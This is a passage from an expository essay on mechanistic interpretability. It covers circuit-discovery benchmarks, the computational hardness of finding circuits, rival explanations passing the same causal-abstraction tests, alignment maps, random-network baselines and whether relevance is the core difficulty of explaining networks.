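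Taking circuits from a ranking is convenient, but it means each circuit must contain all the smaller ones. In the small network, the best single component to remove is not in the best pair to remove. JuntaLearner is also not guaranteed to find the best set of any given size.

### How well it works

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence of random words, and keeping track of which object is in which box. They judged each circuit in three ways. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when all the other heads are patched. Necessity, which they call "kill", is how much disappears when the circuit itself is patched:

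$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{C\text{ patched}}}{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{all patched}}}$$

In the small network, for example, the circuit of $b$ and $d$ has a faithfulness of 1 but a kill score of only 1/11, because $a$ still supplies the 10 when we remove the circuit.

Task specificity, or "net", is the kill score (capped at 1) minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. A circuit that removes 90% of the target behaviour and an average of 30% of the others scores 0.6. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task, weighting small circuits more heavily than a plain average over sizes would.

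| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

MAttr (Matryoshka Attribution, also from 2026) learns a ranking of components by keeping a set of them and patching the rest, which is close to what faithfulness measures. This may be why it does much better on faithfulness than on net.

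The first row overstates JuntaLearner's performance, because the researchers picked the best of many settings using the same scores that the table reports. In the second row, which is a fairer comparison, JuntaLearner does about as well as patching one head at a time. Keeping track of the direction of effects made a bigger difference. The single-head and gradient methods in the table rank heads by how much they *support* the right answer. When the researchers instead ranked heads by the size of the effect in either direction, exact patching's kill score fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

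JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over exact patching is speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

Some evidence suggests that testing sets of heads helps. Training that started with large sets and shrank them gave better predicted scores on all three measures than training on single heads throughout. Witnesses had mixed results, and the default settings for all three models leave them out.

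Measuring specificity also revealed a weakness in EAP-IG. On Qwen3-1.7B, its circuits matched those of the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but their net scores were negative on three tasks. EAP-IG repeatedly selected the same heads for different tasks, so removing them damaged the model more generally.

On a separate public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored higher than exact patching on all three measures, using the same weighting towards small circuits. It beat MAttr on kill and net but not on faithfulness. Each score came from a single training run.

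### Sufficient, minimal and necessary circuits

A better algorithm might still find the best set quickly every time. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether one could exist, using multilayer perceptrons, networks made entirely of ordinary neurons. They asked about several kinds of circuit:

- A *sufficient* circuit gives the same output as the whole network when we remove everything else. It may have to do this for one input or for all of them.
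- A *minimal* circuit is a sufficient one that stops being sufficient if we take anything away.
- A *necessary* circuit shares at least one component with every sufficient circuit, so removing it leaves no sufficient circuit intact.

Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all on, and an output is on exactly when $a$ is on or $b$ and $c$ are both on. Then $a$ by itself is a minimal circuit, and so is the pair $b$ and $c$. This shows that a minimal circuit is not always the smallest possible one. ACDC would return $b$ and $c$ if it tested $a$ first. The pair $a$ and $b$ is necessary, because removing both turns the output off.

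Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a smallest sufficient circuit or a smallest necessary circuit is NP-hard, even for a single input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An algorithm is fast in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. These results rule out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Many circuit-finding problems remain hard even if we accept an approximate answer.

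One might hope to escape by looking only for small circuits. Testing every set of $k$ components out of $n$ takes roughly $n^k$ steps, but for some problems there are algorithms that take

$$f(k) \times n^{c}$$

steps, where $c$ is a constant and only $f$ grows explosively. With $n = 144$, $k = 10$, $f(k) = 2^k$ and $c = 1$, that is about 147,000 steps. Such problems are *fixed-parameter tractable*, and the class of them is FPT. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many circuit problems are W[1]-hard, which means they have no algorithm of this kind unless FPT equals a larger class called W[1]. This holds for various choices of $k$, including features of the network as well as of the circuit. The assumption that the two classes differ is stronger than P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make them equal.

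### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, one reason to believe that FPT and W[1] differ was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for $n$ variables and some constant $c > 0$. If ETH were true, FPT and W[1] would differ.

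OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose result came from an internal Claude model. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of ETH can be true even though ETH is false. FPT and W[1] may still differ, though there is now one fewer argument that they do. Researchers still treat W[1]-hardness as a sign of difficulty, as Siam did in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (November 2026).

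The refutation doesn't settle P versus NP either, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time. It also doesn't reduce the computation needed to search for circuits in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

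### Why trained networks may be easier

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm works on *every* network, which can be true because of a few contrived networks. A typical proof uses a network designed so that its circuits encode the solutions to another hard problem. There is no reason to expect training to produce such a network.

Adolfi and colleagues also found easier questions that are still useful. One is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one component whose removal would break it. Suppose we delete the network's components one by one in any fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at least one deletion must break a working circuit. We can find such a deletion by testing the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half must contain a break, and so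 on. For 144 components this takes at most eight tests. The component we find is necessary in that circuit, but many of the others may not be.

JuntaLearner and exact single-head patching score almost the same on these five tasks, which suggests that interactions between heads may be fairly mild there. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows how well the best possible sets score, and both methods may miss them. Researchers can check a shortcut's choice of pair by testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, which would take about two million forward passes on 200 prompts, but there are too many sets of ten heads to check a larger choice this way.

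Even if trained networks have a structure that makes the search easy, finding that structure may be hard, as it can be for logical formulas. Some formulas have a "strong backdoor", a small set of variables that, however we set them, leaves a formula that is easy to solve. Siam proved that if the easy formulas are those whose variables and clauses form no loops, finding a backdoor of at most $k$ variables is fixed-parameter tractable. If slightly more complicated formulas also count as easy, finding the backdoor is W[1]-hard.

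## When incompatible explanations pass the same test

A researcher with enough computing power to test every set of components might still find several explanations that pass her test but contradict one another. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to networks and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. They count two explanations as incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

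### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did with the IOI task. Or they can propose an algorithm first and then search the network for activations that could hold its variables. A circuit passes if it gives the same outputs as the full network. Testing a proposed algorithm is more elaborate and relies on the theory of causal abstraction.

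Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees tasks with two pairs of objects. In one version, the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ records whether the second does, and the answer is "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states in such a way that interventions correspond:

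$$\tau(\text{network under } i) = \text{algorithm under } \omega(i)$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega$ translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the resulting states. In practice, researchers test this with interchange interventions:

1. Choose a base input, such as star–star and moon–sun. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no".
2. Choose a source input, such as sun–star and moon–moon, in which the first pair doesn't match.
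3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give $B_1$ its value from the source. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes "yes".
4. Run the network on the base input, but copy in from the source run the activations that supposedly hold $B_1$. Check whether the network also answers "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree:

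$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\,A(b;\,B_1 \leftarrow s) = N(b;\,V \leftarrow s)\,\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $b$ the base, $s$ the source, $A$ the algorithm, $N$ the network and $V$ the activations that supposedly hold $B_1$. The test is activation patching with a prediction attached.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on this task in which researchers could find no groups of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$. The algorithm did fit after they rotated the activation space, replacing the neurons with new directions.

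*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. We have to assign each variable its own block of activations in a further step, and according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the same network and algorithm can have more than one valid alignment.

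### Counting explanations of XOR

To measure how bad the problem can get, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

| Strategy | What passed |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each (45,543 in all) |
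| Algorithm first | 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, shared between the only two algorithms tested |

An interpretation here assigns each neuron in the circuit a logic gate consistent with that neuron's activations. The 159 mappings are "minimal", meaning Méloux and colleagues left out any that a broader mapping already covered. Neither strategy gave a unique algorithm or a unique location.

The reason for so many interpretations is easier to see in another XOR network, for which they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In some of these, the two first-layer neurons compute NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0):

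| Inputs | NAND | NOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

No input makes NAND 0 and NOR 1. We can therefore describe a neuron in the next layer as computing either "not NAND" or "neither NAND nor NOR", because the two differ only in that case. The description also depends on where we divide the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. If we divide them at 0.397, both descriptions fit, but if we divide them at 0.151, the neuron computes "if NAND then NOR".

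Some of the rival explanations hardly conflict. Two descriptions that differ only in a case that never occurs agree about every ordinary run. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a second perfect circuit. Two of the four formulas that fitted the second network differ only in their labels, since the same neuron computes "A or B" in one and "neither A nor B" in the other. But some of the ambiguity is real, because each of these formulas fitted equally well when the variable computed by that neuron was assigned to either of two neurons.

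The problem got worse as networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanation, and the circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

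Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

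The researchers acknowledge that these are toy networks without attention heads, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. It might disappear because a language task has an enormous number of prompts on which explanations could differ, whereas XOR has only four distinct inputs. But a language model also has vastly more possible explanations, and the counts from toy networks don't show which effect is larger.

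### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They found one circuit for the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits produced the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. In 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

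Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits are alternative mechanisms that are all active in normal operation, rather than backups that take over after damage. Another of their results makes this less certain. Removing the first circuit leaves over 90% of the second in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

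The smallest circuit they found suggests that setting inputs to zero can itself affect what a circuit does. It has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head in layer 10 to the output, and by itself it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that this head pushes against the right answer in the full model. With the inputs that steer its attention set to zero, the head may suppress every name in the prompt, and so suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't rely on.

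*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) tested smaller groups exhaustively. It used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In each test, he replaced the activations of the neurons in the subset with their values from the first step alone, which in this example is "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

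| Model | Questions on which patching all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate name | Of these, questions on which two non-overlapping subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. The smallest subset that worked had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question. Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was unsure, existing for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so he treats this comparison as exploratory.

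The same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons are enough, and there are 495 such sets, many with no neuron in common. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. One statement, that each neuron lowers the lead by 1, covers all 495 sets, so they are not really rival explanations. The real effects were also roughly additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. So Yavuz's results undermine the claim that a particular group of neurons is *the* cause, but they are weaker evidence that the model has several separate mechanisms. They also cover only the 12 neurons he selected in each case, in small models.

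### When the translation does the work

The freedom to translate creates a further problem for the algorithm-first strategy. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with a circuit for the two-pairs task. The circuit computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer $D_2$ in one step from all four objects. Suppose we define $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as "$D_1$ equals $D_2$". Then $B_2$ is true exactly when the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" exactly when $B_1$ equals $B_2$. Under this translation the circuit follows the two-step algorithm, even though it never checks the second pair by itself and $D_1$ has no effect on its answer. The translation also gives "setting $B_1$" a strange meaning, because we have to replace the rule that computes $D_2$.

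Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far such freedom can go. They consider alignment maps, invertible functions that re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates. A researcher changes one of the new coordinates, converts the result back into activations and lets the network continue. Rotation is a simple, linear alignment map. The theorem allows any invertible map, however complicated, and makes five assumptions:

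1. We could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one, as we can with texts.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare.
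5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task fits the network perfectly, with an IIA of 1.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can make each new coordinate a code number for the whole input. From that number we can work out the value of any variable in any algorithm. An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from two inputs, usually into a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map is in effect a huge lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and it can convert each mixture back into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist, and the first ensures that there are enough of them for every mixture to have its own.

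The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used Pythia language models of different sizes and a simple algorithm for the IOI task with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The maps also fitted, though less well, the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

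Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tried, with 410 million parameters, the linear map's score rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Their intuition is that this is a reason to trust linear maps, but they admit that they can't justify it formally.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score means almost nothing. They can use maps of intermediate complexity, but there is no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

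The trained maps did not always succeed, though. One algorithm for the two-pairs task copies the first object into a variable before computing the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the non-linear one was too small. On the IOI task, the non-linear map failed when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. A lookup table should fail in the same way, because it has no entries for new names.

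### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness and that researchers should check their methods on networks with random weights. If a method finds an equally good explanation in a random network, its success on the trained network is no evidence of a learned mechanism.

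The check takes little compute. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. The smallest p-value she can get is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 randomised networks are enough to get below 0.05. She can also randomise only part of the network, to test whether the result depends on that part, or compare against a partly trained version. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps fail the check because they already score 100% on randomised networks, and a trained network can't score higher.

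A random control has to match the claim, as Eftekharizadeh's null tests did. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons also mattered on new questions. But when he replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

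A baseline comparison can't distinguish between two explanations that both beat the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and treats the comparison as a minimal test. A trained network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, while a random network contains none of them. Explanations based on different pathways could then all pass.

### Is it the subspace the network uses?

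Alignment maps can mislead even when they are linear. Suppose a network receives an input $x$ that is either 1 or −1, and has three activations:

$$p = x, \qquad d = 0, \qquad r = x, \qquad \text{output} = 3d + r$$

The network's answer is the sign of the output. On ordinary inputs $d$ is always 0, and nothing reads $p$, so the answer depends entirely on $r$. Now take the input 1 and patch in values from the input −1, either for $r$ or for the average of $p$ and $d$, keeping the difference between $p$ and $d$ fixed:

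| | $p$ | $d$ | $r$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 1, with $r$ patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 1, with the average of $p$ and $d$ patched | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Both patches make the answer negative and also work in the other direction, so each has an IIA of 1 for the variable "sign of the input". But the average of $p$ and $d$ carries information about the input only through $p$, which does not affect the output. It affects the output only through $d$, which never changes on ordinary inputs, so patching the average works by activating a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

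Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching a subspace of activations can produce this sort of "interpretability illusion". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu's group argued, among other things, that an explanation found this way still lets us predict and control the model. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how we define causation.

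In the small network, each side is right about a different claim. Patching either $r$ or the average can change the answer, but an explanation of why the network gave a positive answer to the input 1 has to cite $r$, because $d$ was 0 throughout the run. We can also tell the two apart by holding $d$ at 0 as a witness. Patching the average then no longer changes the answer, but patching $r$ still does. This is harder in large models, because a researcher may not know which dormant directions to hold fixed.

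### Choosing among the survivors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general definition that helps to sort the possible responses. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simple model that answers questions $q$ about the network, such as "what would the output be if we set this activation to 2?" The quality of the explanation is its average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{error of } e \text{ on question } q\big]$$

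The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the explanations we allow has the lowest error. If several have zero error on every question, we can narrow them to one by allowing fewer explanations or asking more questions.

Restricting the alignment maps lets fewer explanations pass the test. Linear maps are a reasonable choice because the next layer starts by multiplying activations by weights, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite linear results for arithmetic, factual recall and many other tasks, and in 2025 they knew of no pretrained language model in which researchers had found a causal variable stored non-linearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a non-linear code, in which the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. Requiring linear maps also doesn't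 guarantee a unique explanation. The misleading average of $p$ and $d$ is linear, and the rival XOR mappings needed no elaborate change of coordinates.

It seems better to also require that a map work on inputs unlike those it was trained on, as Sutter and colleagues did when they tested theirs on new names. This rules out a lookup table, whatever its form, without assuming how the network stores its variables. The requirement is only as strong as the difference between the training and test inputs, since their non-linear maps did work on new prompts with familiar names.

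Preferring simpler explanations also rules some out. It counts heavily against a map that stores an answer for every pair of inputs. But it can't decide between equally simple explanations, for example when either of two redundant neurons could produce the output alone. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation merely because it has one more component. And there are at least two things to simplify, the algorithm and the map, and simplifying one may complicate the other.

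One response is to require several kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out, which IIA, as researchers now use it, does not require. They also recommend the "inner interpretability" framework of Martina Vilas and colleagues, which borrows from cognitive neuroscience and tests an explanation against many criteria at several levels. This is the most promising response when rival explanations predict different results for an experiment, as with $r$ and the average of $p$ and $d$. It is less useful for the rival gates in the XOR network. We could force the neurons into NAND 0 and NOR 1 and see how the next neuron responds, but the result would describe a state that the network never enters on its own.

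Researchers can also accept more than one explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when a question has no unique answer, researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, rather than just the one their method returned. This seems right for explanations that make the same predictions for every experiment we care about. But two algorithms with the same IIA often haven't been tested on the full range of interventions. If their predictions differ for an untried intervention, they can't both be right about it, and with a neural network a researcher can usually run the experiment.

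## Is relevance the core difficulty of causal explanation?

One diagnosis of why networks are hard to explain, even with complete access, is that the hardest part of causal explanation is telling what is relevant from what merely has some influence. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation has to cite what is relevant to the fact it explains and leave out what isn't.
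2. Almost everything in a network has some influence on the output.
3. Every test of relevance presupposes a comparison, a set of variables and a candidate set.
4. The record of the computation doesn't settle those choices.
5. So relevance is hard to establish even with complete access.

All four premises are open to objection. Even if the argument works, it shows only that relevance is *a* difficulty. Relevance is the core difficulty only if solving it would leave little else to do.

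### Why leave anything out?

One could object that we leave things out of explanations only because people have limited patience, and that a reader with unlimited time and memory would need just the full record of weights and activations.

But to find out whether an activation mattered to a positive label, this reader would still have to use the record to recompute the label without that activation, and then do the same for the other activations. She would have an explanation only after doing this work.

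It is also easy to produce something that sounds like an explanation if it doesn't have to cite what is relevant. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes a project in which researchers recorded people playing the video game Frogger and occasionally stopped them to ask why they had just made a move. The researchers then trained a network on the answers to produce similar remarks about the moves of a second network playing the game. The remarks were quick and natural, but they reflected what a person might have said in the same position. A remark could mention an approaching car even if the car had no effect on the move. Grimsley seems right to call these remarks rationalisations and to deny that they are explanations.

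### Pruning the weakest activations

A recent result from the interpretability company Goodfire casts doubt on the premise that almost everything has some influence. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their blocks of neurons for each token. If so much can be removed with so little effect, perhaps most of a network has no influence worth mentioning.

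However, pruning a weak activation barely changes it, since it moves from near zero to zero. Setting the same activation to a large value might have a large effect. So the result is evidence that these activations are mostly irrelevant when their actual values are compared with zero, but not that they lack influence.

The loss is also an average over many tokens. If it was 2 before the pruning, it rose by 0.058. The average would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the loss on the other one rose by 5.8, which would make the correct token about 330 times less probable. An activation can therefore be irrelevant to the average loss and still explain the model's prediction for that one token.

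Still, if the result holds widely, it makes the problem smaller. In a model with a million neuron activations per token, researchers would have 80,000 left to sort through.

### Thermometers and iron filings

Tests of relevance presuppose choices. A good objection is that all measurement does, so this tells us nothing special about relevance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that researchers should ask how much of an interpretation depends on how they measured, and they point out that the same is true in other sciences.

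Two good thermometers in the same room agree, but two good ablation methods can give effects of 3 and 0.2 for the same activation. Knowing which quantity each method measured doesn't settle which quantity was worth measuring.

Joshi and colleagues use the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, to show how a set of tests can miss a difference. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. In a neural network, an experimenter can make any intervention she likes, since she can set any activations to any values. But she can't try them all, and the data she already has may not suggest which to try, just as a complete table of the filings' weights and shapes wouldn't have suggested using a magnet.

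### Do neurons settle the choice of variables?

The most interesting objection to the argument is that the network itself determines which variables to use. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. He had helped find what became a standard example of superposition, in which a car feature in an image model seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that interpretation was wrong, because nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons.

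Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture. With architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model, even by its most generous measure.

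If he is right, researchers need to worry much less about which directions in activation space to treat as variables. But he presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. Even with readable neurons, researchers would have other choices to make. In the earlier example, $n_1 = s+t$ and $n_2 = s-t$, and the output depends only on the sum of the two neurons. Someone who knew what each neuron responded to would still have to discover that the sum was the variable to cite. Facts about the neurons also don't determine whether to compare "Mary" with "John" or with every other word.

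In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept that the network doesn't determine the variables but deny that this is a problem. Biologists may treat the firing of a neuron as a single event or break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues suggest that researchers see feature splitting in sparse autoencoders as a defect because they assume a network has one true decomposition. Without that assumption, we can choose a decomposition to suit our goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

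Judging relevance by a goal removes the demand for a uniquely correct answer, but we can rarely work out from the goal alone which variables serve it. An engineer who wants to stop a model from deceiving people still has to find the variables that let her do so, and she may find several sets that work equally well on her tests.

### What the premises prove

The premises establish that, even with complete access, someone has to add a comparison, variables and candidates before the question "is this relevant?" has an answer. It doesn't follow that adding them is hard. In the score-and-label network, we could state a comparison in a few words and answer the question with one subtraction.

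In real networks, the question is also hard because there are too many combinations of components to test, some causes are hidden in error nodes, and incompatible explanations can pass the same test, as the 85 perfect circuits in a tiny XOR network did. The argument needs some of these facts as extra premises, and with them its conclusion seems correct.

We can examine whether relevance is the *core* difficulty by imagining a tool that returns the relevant factors when we give it a fact about the output, a comparison and a set of variables. The rival diagnoses are then different views about what we would still lack if we had this tool.

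### Grimsley's argument from surgical intervention

Grimsley would reply that no such tool could exist, because nobody can carry out the interventions that causal explanation requires. His argument is roughly this:

1. On Woodward's account, a causal explanation requires a pattern of counterfactual dependence, meaning facts about what would have happened if something had been different.
2. To find this pattern, we have to change one variable "surgically", so that any change in the effect comes only through that variable.
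3. A deep network has so many interconnected nodes that we can't disentangle one node's value from the values of the others.
4. So surgical intervention is impossible, and causal explanation fails.

Grimsley grants that researchers could intervene surgically on a network's attention weights, but holds that nobody can do the same to the rest of the system. In one experiment he discusses, a network rated film reviews from very negative to very positive, and its attention weights marked words like "waste" as important. The computer scientists Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace then found other attention weights that marked words like "was" and left the rating the same. In another experiment, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith deleted many of the highest attention weights, again without changing the output.

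The third step is wrong. A neuron's value normally depends on many others, but overwriting it cuts that dependence. A surgical intervention allows values downstream to change. Researchers now overwrite values this way thousands of times in a single study, and they could already do it when Grimsley was writing. Hu and colleagues cite work, also from 2020, in which David Bau's group found units with a recognisable meaning in image networks and changed the networks' behaviour by manipulating those units.

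A weaker version of the argument can be defended. Setting one neuron is surgical with respect to that neuron, but not always with respect to the quantity a researcher cares about. In the example with $s$ and $t$, changing $n_1$ alone changes both. But this is again a problem of choosing variables, and it doesn't limit what the researcher can intervene on.

Grimsley also says that people could not take in a complete account of the causal relations among a network's nodes. He is right, but that is a reason to select the relevant relations rather than give up on causal explanation. He prefers to look for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones, although he concludes that none of them works yet. His example of a mathematical explanation is the puzzle of whether one can walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. One can't, because all four areas of land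 have an odd number of bridges. That explanation succeeds partly because it leaves out the bridges' length and material. Deriving a network's output from all its weights is also mathematical, but it leaves nothing out, so the problem of relevance remains.

### Relevance and role

Hu and colleagues think relevance is only one step towards a mechanism. A component is causally relevant if changing it affects the behaviour. Its causal role is what it does in the computation, and one experimental result may be compatible with several roles. Here is a small example:

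$$y = c \times g$$

Suppose a prompt contains the number 3 and asks the network to repeat it. The activation $c$ copies the number, and $g$ is 1 if the prompt asks for the number and 0 if it doesn't.

| | $c$ | $g$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
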